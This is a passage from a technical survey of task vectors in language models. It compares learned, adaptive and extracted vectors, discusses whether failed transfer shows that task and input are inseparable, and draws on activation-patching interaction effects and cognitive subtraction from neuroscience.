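Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit In-context Learning*, inject at every layer and every token of the query. They run the model on each example separately and record what the attention heads and the small network add to the last token at each layer. Averaging these records over the examples gives two vectors per layer, $\bar a_\ell$ and $\bar m_\ell$. In a zero-shot prompt, the usual update of a hidden state becomes

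$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + (\lambda^a_\ell\,\bar a_\ell + \beta^a_\ell\, a_\ell) + (\lambda^m_\ell\,\bar m_\ell + \beta^m_\ell\, m_\ell),$$

where $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the heads and the network would have added anyway. The four scalars per layer are trained on the same few examples, which makes 128 numbers for Llama-2-7B.

On nine classification tasks, this method averaged 75.1%, compared with 76.4% for real examples, 66.2% for Hendel and colleagues' vector and 58.1% for the model alone. Injecting in only the middle third of the layers gave 64.1%, and injecting at only the last token gave 66.8%, so injecting in more layers and at more tokens both seem to help.

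However, much of the gain depends on the scalars. When the method could only add the vectors with positive weights, leaving $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ unchanged, it scored 63.6%. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* tested the same model on eight of the nine tasks with the scalars left at their starting values, and accuracy rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%. In the original study, which trained the scalars, accuracy on those eight tasks rose from about 60% to 77%. The two studies used different numbers of examples, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The $\beta$ scalars also strengthen or weaken the model's own processing of the query, which no added vector can do.

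Yang et al. went further and trained the vector itself, with every one of its numbers free. They added it to zero-shot prompts and adjusted it until the right answers became more likely. The table shows average accuracy on seven tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, including capitals, antonyms and sentiment:

| Where they injected | Extracted hidden state | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, middle layer | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
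| Last five tokens, middle layer | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2% | 0.4% | 51.4% |

Eight real examples gave slightly under 80%. One vector at one token and one layer was therefore enough for these tasks, if it was the right one. Adding the extracted vectors in more places made them perform worse. For the function vector, this may be because the combined addition was too strong, since Yang et al. added a full copy at each layer, whereas Saglam and colleagues gave each layer its own vector.

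### A new vector for every query

In *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compute new vectors for each query instead of using a fixed one. A small language model, GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, reads the query, and a trained linear mapping expands its last hidden state into one vector for each layer of a larger model. Kang and colleagues multiply these vectors by a constant and add them to the larger model's hidden states at the last token. They train GPT-2 and the mapping together on correct answers and leave the larger model unchanged.

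They used 20 tasks in five categories, and worded the test prompts differently from the training prompts. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Language | Reasoning | Knowledge | Maths | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 32.2% | 31.6% | 42.5% | 14.0% | 35.5% | 31.1% |
| 16 random examples | 60.6% | 56.0% | 70.6% | 26.7% | 62.1% | 55.2% |
| 16 examples similar to the query | 56.8% | 56.6% | 69.4% | 29.0% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
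| Implicit in-context learning | 52.4% | 48.4% | 52.2% | 17.9% | 45.6% | 43.3% |
| Adaptive Task Vectors | 61.0% | 76.1% | 73.0% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 62.1% |

On five tasks left out of training, the adaptive vectors averaged 63.4%, compared with 56.4% for similar examples. Maths was the exception in both Llama and Mistral-7B. Kang and colleagues suggest that a maths problem benefits from a worked example that uses the same procedure, and their vectors don't provide one.

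The comparison with 16 examples is uneven because GPT-2 had learned from the tasks' training data. LoRA is a fairer comparison because it was trained too, and it scored 56.0% on the 20 tasks and 52.0% on the five new ones. Kang and colleagues also prove that their method and LoRA can produce the same updates if they have the same rank. But the LoRA matrix in their proof depends on the current hidden state, so it reproduces the update for one input at a time, while ordinary LoRA has to use the same matrix for every input.

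*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* adapts the vector in a simpler way. For 256 unlabelled queries, it computes the last token's final-layer hidden state with and without examples in the prompt. It then fits a matrix $W$ that predicts the difference between the two states from the state without examples. A new query gets the vector $Wh$, where $h$ is its hidden state without examples.

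In Llama-3.1-8B, a query-dependent vector injected at the final layer averaged 75.2% on eight classification tasks. A constant vector at the same layer scored 55.7%, below the 63.5% that the model reached with no vector. The paper concludes that the vector has to depend on the query. This result is almost inevitable at the final layer, because only the output step remains and a constant vector can only raise or lower each label's score by the same amount for every text. Hendel and colleagues' fixed vector, injected at a better layer, scored 70.8% in the same study. Adapting to the query therefore improved accuracy by about 5 points over a good fixed vector, compared with about 20 over the constant vector at the final layer. It hardly helped on numerical linear regression, where the squared error was 5.13, compared with 5.23 for the function vector and 3.97 for real examples.

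A successor, *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (October 2026), trains two vectors for questions about images: a "context" vector, part of which changes with the prompt, and a "readout" vector. With the context vector alone, the share of prompts on which the right answer outranked the other possible answers rose by 10 to 14 percentage points in two collections. But the model produced the right answer on only 0.3% of prompts in one collection and 10.5% in the other, because the most probable next word usually wasn't an answer. Adding the readout vector fixed this. The context vector also made the answer depend more on the image, which suggests that it helps the model process the query instead of just favouring certain answers.

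A theoretical result suggests that a single added vector will fall short. According to *Learning without training* (2025), the effect of a prompt's context on a transformer layer is mathematically equivalent to a low-rank change in the layer's weights plus an added vector. The weight change multiplies the layer's input, so its effect can differ between queries. Injecting a task vector supplies only the added vector and leaves the weights unchanged. However, the equivalence doesn't show that one weight change would work for every query.

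### Which failures these studies tested

| Method | Same vector for every query? | Difficulty it was tested on | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable Task Vectors, Saglam and colleagues | Yes | Weak vectors on simple text tasks; regression | Two-way rules, answers in several parts, intermediate results |
| Implicit in-context learning, Li and colleagues | Yes | Weak vectors on classification | Multi-step reasoning and open-ended writing, as they acknowledge |
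| Directly trained vectors, Yang et al. | Yes | Sums of two tasks; longer answers with one attitude throughout | Order of steps, counting, a different rule for each word |
| Adaptive Task Vectors, Kang and colleagues | No | New wording; maths and reasoning questions | Two-way rules, separate scores for intermediate results |
| Linear mapping, *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* | No | Classification; regression | Two-way rules, answers in several parts, chains of steps |
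| Context and readout vectors, *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* | Partly | Questions about images | Two-way rules, chains of steps |

The test of summed vectors most closely matches a failure described earlier. Yang et al. trained one vector to translate English into French and another to turn masculine nouns into feminine ones. Adding the two vectors made the model turn "actor" into "actrice" more reliably than real examples did. Plain addition worked here, but the two steps give the same result in either order, so this test doesn't address the argument about order.

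None of the six studies tried swapping the case of letters. A simple experiment would be to train one fixed vector, or one per layer, to swap the case of half the alphabet and then test it on the other half. Wu and colleagues' learned vectors for reasoning come closer to multi-step tasks, but they were tested on models that wrote out their steps.

### Finding information and adding it

Even a success on such a task would be ambiguous, because training may either recover information that the model already forms when it reads the examples but that the usual extraction misses, or add information that the model never formed. In the second case, the success would show that the later layers can use such a representation, but not that the model forms one in an ordinary run.

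Task vectors can clearly add ability beyond what a model gets from examples. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* also transferred a mapping learned on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion-parameter version, which took on the larger model's strengths and weaknesses. On classifying sentences as subjective or objective, the small model scored 76% with real examples and 90% with the transferred mapping. On classifying questions, where the large model did worse with examples than the small one, the transfer reduced accuracy from 84% to 71%.

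With the model's own activations, the contributions of the averaged vectors and the trained scalars are harder to separate. When Li and colleagues replaced the averages with random noise, accuracy fell to 35%, so the averages must contain something useful. But pairing the example texts with random labels before extracting the averages made little difference, whereas training the scalars on random labels made the method fail. The scalars also formed separate clusters for different tasks. The averages seem to supply the general setting, while information about which label belongs with which text seems to come largely from training the scalars.

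The number of trained values limits how much training can add. Saglam and colleagues' method can only reweight the average outputs of existing heads, while Yang et al. train all 4,096 values of the vector freely. A freely trained vector may also do less than its score suggests. Yang et al. trained one to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it scored 46% on a second task with the same two labels and 0% on sentiment. Guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so the vector may have transferred little more than the labels.

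### What a query-dependent vector gives up

A vector computed from the query can, in principle, remove every failure on a task that the model can do from examples. Horiba and colleagues, for example, compute a difference vector for each query before they average. Adding a query's vector to its zero-shot state at the final layer gives exactly $h(t,x)$, the state with examples, so the model produces the same next token as it would with the examples. A longer answer needs a new vector for each token. The method works for swapping case, counting colours and naming the capital of a landmark's country, whether or not the hidden state keeps the task separate from the input. A good score from such vectors is therefore not evidence that the hidden state keeps them separate.

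A small model that supplies the vectors could do the difficult part of a task itself. In case swapping, it could send the vector for "to uppercase" when it reads "a" and the vector for "to lowercase" when it reads "B", so the larger model would never have to choose the direction. Given a landmark, the small model might even send the country. Measuring how much GPT-2 contributes in Kang and colleagues' system would require training it to answer the same questions alone. They found that injecting the vectors in the lowest third of Llama's layers gave 60.5%, while the top third gave 32.6%, barely above zero-shot. Llama evidently does a good deal of processing after it receives the vectors, but they could still contain part of the answer.

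The linear mapping is an intermediate case. The vector $Wh$ changes with the query, but the matrix $W$ is the same for all queries, so $W$ could serve as $\theta$ in Hendel and colleagues' equation, a separate representation of the task. However, the researchers fitted $W$ from outside the model, and the experiment does not show that the model contains anything like it.

A set of vectors for several layers fits the equation more directly if it is the same for every query, because it is then just a longer $\theta$. The set could include different vectors for different tokens of the answer, as the mixed tasks seem to require. If such a set, extracted from Llama's own activations on some letters, made the model swap the case of other letters, that would support the claim that the model represents the rule separately from the input. It would also show that the single vector failed because activations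 were read from only one place.

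## Does failed transfer show that task and input are inseparable?

Single extracted vectors fail at swapping case, at mixed tasks and at counting. It is tempting to conclude that on these tasks the model doesn't keep the task apart from the input at all. The argument would run as follows:

1. If a model represented the task separately from the input, a vector taken from prompts about other inputs would make it do the task on any new input.
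2. For many tasks, no such vector does.
3. So the model doesn't represent these tasks separately.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. If "separately" only means "transferable", the first premise is true by definition and the conclusion repeats the second. The argument is interesting only if "separately" describes an ordinary run, where the examples are in the prompt and nobody injects anything. Here, the word means that some pattern of activity depends on the task but not on the query, and that later layers use this pattern to produce the answer.

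### Would a separate representation always transfer?

A pattern can be separate from the input and still be spread across several places. Suppose a model stores half of an instruction at one token and half at another, and the later layers act only when both halves are present. Moving the state from just one of those tokens would then have no effect.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how to measure this kind of dependence. They study activation patching, which means copying an internal state from one run of a model into another and recording how the output changes. An experimenter can restore one component, by copying its state from an intact prompt into a run on a corrupted one, or corrupt one component in an otherwise intact run. The two experiments can disagree because of an interaction:

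$$\mathrm{INT} = Y_{\text{intact}} - Y_{\text{one restored}} - Y_{\text{one corrupted}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Here $Y$ measures the output, for example by how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one. If $Y$ is 1 when two components are both intact and 0 otherwise, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Restoring one component while the other stays corrupted leaves $Y$ at 0, so the restored component seems to have no effect. Corrupting that same component while the other is intact lowers $Y$ from 1 to 0, so it seems to account for the whole output.

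In one task for GPT-2 small, for example, the prompt mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, and the model has to continue with the other name. Some of the attention heads involved detect the repetition. Restoring these heads alone has almost no effect because they need other heads to be active.

Injecting a task vector into a zero-shot prompt is a restoring experiment, so it can miss a state that works only in combination with others. The function-vector procedure has the same problem earlier, when it selects attention heads. Todd and colleagues ranked heads by restoring them one at a time in prompts with shuffled answers, so a head that works only together with others would score near zero and be left out of the vector.

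Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that the interaction can be large only if the two prompts put the model in very different states. On a grammar task where the prompts differ by one word, restoring and corrupting ranked the heads of GPT-2 small in almost the same order (correlation 0.996). With less similar prompts, the correlation fell to about 0.5, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Nearly all the text in a ten-example prompt is missing from a zero-shot prompt, so the interactions in task-vector experiments could well be large, though the study didn't test any such experiments.

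The first premise also assumes that injection does no damage, but overwriting can erase information about the new query. This is probably not the usual cause of failure, because function vectors, which erase nothing, also performed poorly on the same tasks in Qwen3.

Transfer may also fail because the later layers need a cue that a zero-shot prompt doesn't contain. The concept vectors of Opiełka and colleagues would have failed a test that used only zero-shot prompts.

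The premise is much safer when applied to the stronger claim in Hendel and colleagues' equation, which puts everything the later layers use from the examples into one state $\theta$. If that were true at some layer, moving the state should work, apart from contamination by the dummy query. Failures at every layer are therefore evidence against a single $\theta$, as in the mixed tasks, but the task could still be represented separately from the input across several tokens or layers.

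### How much a failed search can show

The second premise is that no vector works, but an experiment can only show that the vectors tried didn't work. A failed search is stronger evidence the more likely it was to find a working vector if one existed. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that one exists. If the search had a 90% chance of finding it, failure lowers that probability to 9%. If the search had only a 30% chance, the probability falls only to 41%.

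The usual searches can miss task vectors that exist. Nadaf extracted antonym vectors from base Llama-3.1-8B with eight templates and tested each on new words in the same template. The vector from "Given the word X, the antonym is" reached 92% accuracy, but the one from "X has the opposite meaning of" reached 10%. Accuracy for plurals ranged from 16% to 100%. Vectors that did badly in their own template generally did badly in others too, so much of the failure came from the extraction. A researcher who had used only the worst template would have concluded that antonyms don't transfer.

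Other transfers fail because the model can barely do the task even with examples. In the same Llama model, a vector for naming a thing's category, such as "animal" for "dog", worked only 8.5% of the time, and five examples in the prompt worked 9% of the time. In base Gemma-2-9B, the vector reached 90% and the examples 92%.

Spelling a word backwards is a fairer example of failure. The instruction-tuned Llama did this correctly 47% of the time with examples but 18.5% with a vector, even though Nadaf searched over layers and strengths and reported the best result. The case-swapping result is stronger evidence because the same method on the same model produced good vectors for each direction separately, so the extraction is unlikely to have been broken. But both searches covered only extracted vectors, and the trained vectors of Yang et al. show that extraction can miss vectors that work.

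Sometimes a proof can replace the search, as with the argument that a fixed vector can't contain the country of every landmark. But this argument doesn't support the second premise. A landmark's country isn't part of the task, so a separate representation of the task shouldn't contain it.

### From successful transfer to separation

Researchers more often argue from successful transfer. If a vector computed from other inputs makes the model do the task on a new input, they conclude that the model represents the task separately from the input. This argument has two weaknesses. An average of hidden states can be useful even when those states are not sums of a task part and an input part, and the vector may need to contain very little information to make the model do the task.

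A program could have a numbered list of procedures in which procedure 17 gives antonyms. The number is the same for every word, and copying it from one run to another makes the second run give antonyms too. But the number contains nothing about antonyms, and procedure 17 could be a table of word pairs, with no general rule separate from the inputs. A task vector might similarly select something the model learned in training. The model would then represent *which* task to do separately from the input, but not necessarily *how* to do it.

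In each of the six models Nadaf tested, tasks with higher accuracy before injection also had higher accuracy with the vector (correlations between 0.73 and 0.87). Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has. The correlation fits the idea of selection, though easy tasks would probably score higher under any explanation.

Selection from a list of procedures can't explain every successful transfer. In regression experiments by Yang, Lin and colleagues, copying a hidden state worked even though each prompt had its own random weights. No finite list could cover every set of weights, so the state must have carried some information about the weights themselves. But those models were small and trained only on regression. For a word task in a large pretrained model, transfer alone doesn't show whether the state encodes a rule or only identifies a procedure on a list.

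### Working vectors and unreadable answers

Nadaf's *Steerable but Not Decodable* is the most detailed attempt to find out what successful vectors contain. Nadaf computed each vector from 15 queries, run with and without five examples, then scaled it by a factor of 0.5 to 5 and added it to the last token's hidden state.

Two results support Todd and colleagues' view that a task vector triggers a computation in the layers above. First, Nadaf applied the model's output step to each vector and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens, which should include the right answers if the vector promotes them directly. On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of these tokens, depending on the model, were correct answers to the task. Even for vectors with over 90% accuracy, most of the tokens were meaningless fragments. Second, the best layers for injection were early. For capital cities in base Llama, the best was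 layer 6 or 7 of 32 on average.

Nadaf also makes the stronger claim that some vectors bring out answers that none of the methods tried could read beforehand. This claim rests on the ten cases in which the logit lens missed the answer. The lens might have failed because earlier layers use a different scale from the last one, so Nadaf trained a correction for each layer. The corrected lens still missed the answer in 13 of 14 such cases, which were counted slightly differently. The search with a small neural network also missed it in five of the ten. To check that this network wasn't just learning which answers were common, Nadaf trained a second network on the same hidden states with the answers shuffled among the inputs.

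This control is a good one, but it undermines the strongest version of the claim. Three of the five remaining cases are about the colours of objects. The test counts an answer as found if it is among the network's top ten, and there are only about eight possible colours. The control network therefore scored about 90% or more, so the test could not have detected real information about colour. The network also missed answers that the simpler logit lens found. On the past tense in base Gemma, the network found none and the logit lens found 67%, perhaps because the network was tested on words whose answers it had never seen in training.

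The scoring may also be a problem. Nadaf counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first few tokens the model wrote, but used the lens to check only for the answer's first token in the next position. For capitals in base Llama, the best vector gave 88% accuracy, yet the right capital was in the lens's top ten at most 7.8% of the time at any layer after the injection. At the last layer, the lens output is practically the model's own prediction of the next token, so the two figures are compatible only if the model usually wrote something else before the capital, such as a line break, or if the lens check used a slightly different token. Some of the "unreadable" answers may therefore have been readable one token later or in another spelling.

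It is also hard to infer a separate task representation from these results, because the zero-shot prompts already name the task. A vector that conveyed only "answer now, in one word" might raise accuracy as much as one that conveyed "give the capital". Nadaf's transfer study can't distinguish these possibilities, because all 4,032 of its pairs involve moving a vector between templates for the same task. Injecting the antonym vector into prompts for plurals would help distinguish them, since higher accuracy on plurals would show that the vector isn't specific to antonyms. Hendel and colleagues' test with conflicting examples is better evidence on this point, because the vector had to override a task shown in the prompt.

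### States the model doesn't reach by itself

A vector can also produce the right answer through a route the model never uses on ordinary text. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this a dormant parallel pathway. For example, a hypothetical model's state might consist of two numbers. The first differs between two inputs, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 in ordinary runs, but later layers would respond if it changed.

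Say the states are (0, 0) for one input and (2, 0) for the other. An experimenter copies only the part of the difference that lies along the diagonal direction, where both numbers change equally. That part is (1, 1), so the first state becomes (1, 1). The output now changes because the second number is 1, a value it never takes naturally, wrongly suggesting that the model uses the first number.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common interventions often push hidden states away from those the model produces naturally. This is sometimes harmless, but sometimes it activates hidden pathways. To find out how often the harmful kind occurs, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts. They then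 trained an intervention to change "he" to "she" or the reverse. For the three types of pathway that drive neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the intervention's successes depended mainly on a planted pathway. The altered states in these cases were often closer to natural hidden states than those in genuine successes, so checking that an altered state looks normal is not enough to rule out a planted pathway.

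Without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. The figure was at most 0.2% for adding a difference of averages, the method closest to an ordinary task vector, even when the difference was multiplied by up to 5. The tasks were pronouns, verb agreement and naming the right person, not learning from examples. The check also caught 80% to 94% of planted cases with neurons outside their range, but at most 2.6% of those where each neuron was within its range and only the combination was unusual. Adding a task vector to a zero-shot prompt could plausibly create such combinations, because it puts a state that normally follows examples into a prompt that has none.

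Trained vectors call for more caution than extracted ones. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines a method that learns which direction of a hidden state to copy between two runs. Copying only that direction often changes the output more than copying the whole state. In one test on film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input would.

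Part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole state because the rest can push the output in the opposite direction. If one part pushes the output by 3 and the rest pushes it by −2, the whole pushes it by 1. A training objective that rewards larger effects will pick the first part and leave out the rest, even though the model always produces both together. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess effect disappeared.

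The same caution applies to Yang et al.'s trained vectors, which give higher accuracy than eight real examples. The extra accuracy can't come from a better copy of what the model forms when it reads those examples, since the model does worse with the examples themselves. A freely trained vector also isn't limited to parts of a state that the model forms naturally. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to get the model to do the task, but it does if the vector is meant to show how the model represents the task on its own.

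### Subtracting one task from another

An experimenter might try to isolate the task more directly by keeping the text fixed, changing only the task, and subtracting one hidden state from the other. Brain researchers have long used this design, which they call cognitive subtraction. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* explains that the two conditions have similar inputs and responses but differ in the thinking that connects input to response, so a difference in brain activity should come from that thinking.

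The method relies on pure insertion, the assumption that adding one mental process leaves the others as they were. Friston, Price and colleagues (1996), in *The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction*, tested this by varying object recognition and name retrieval independently. A region at the lower side of the brain responded to recognising objects, and retrieving the name strongly changed that response. Yet retrieving a name did not activate the region by itself. Made-up activity levels with this pattern might be:

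| | No name retrieved | Name retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| No object recognised | 10 | 10 |
| Object recognised | 14 | 20 |

Subtracting along the top row gives 0, which suggests that the region has no part in retrieving names. Subtracting along the bottom row gives 6. The contribution of name retrieval depends on whether the person also recognises an object, so neither number measures it in general. This dependence can't be detected in a study with only one of the rows.

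The same problem arises in language models. As with the difference vectors of Horiba and colleagues, subtracting the hidden states for two tasks on the same query removes the query part but not the interaction between task and query. In the made-up states from the earlier interaction example, "opposite" minus "French" is (3, −4) for "big" and (3, −1) for "hot". An experimenter who tested only "big" would take (3, −4) for the difference between the tasks. Averaging over both words gives (3, −2.5), which is not the correct difference for either word.

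Nadaf's vectors are also computed by subtraction, and the template names the task in both conditions, with and without examples. If adding examples left the model's processing of the template and query unchanged (pure insertion), whatever the model learned about the task from the template alone would cancel. The vector would then contain only what the examples add, including a tendency to give short answers. If pure insertion doesn't hold, the vector also contains changes in how the model processes the template and query. A comparison with shuffled examples would keep the length, layout and vocabulary the same, but it wouldn't remove these interactions.

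But finding an interaction doesn't prove that the task and the input are inseparable. Friston and Price (2001), in *Dynamic representations and generative models of brain function*, argue that a brain area can represent different things at different times because other areas influence it. A separate "retrieve the name" signal from another area could strengthen the response to objects, which would produce the numbers in the table. In a transformer, a task signal that is independent of the query at one layer can change how the next layer processes the query, so later hidden states will contain an interaction.

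Brain researchers deal with this by varying both factors, so they can measure the interaction instead of assuming it is zero. Arora and colleagues did the equivalent in Llama with their combinations of months. They also removed each interaction from the model to see which ones affected the answer, which brain imaging can't do.
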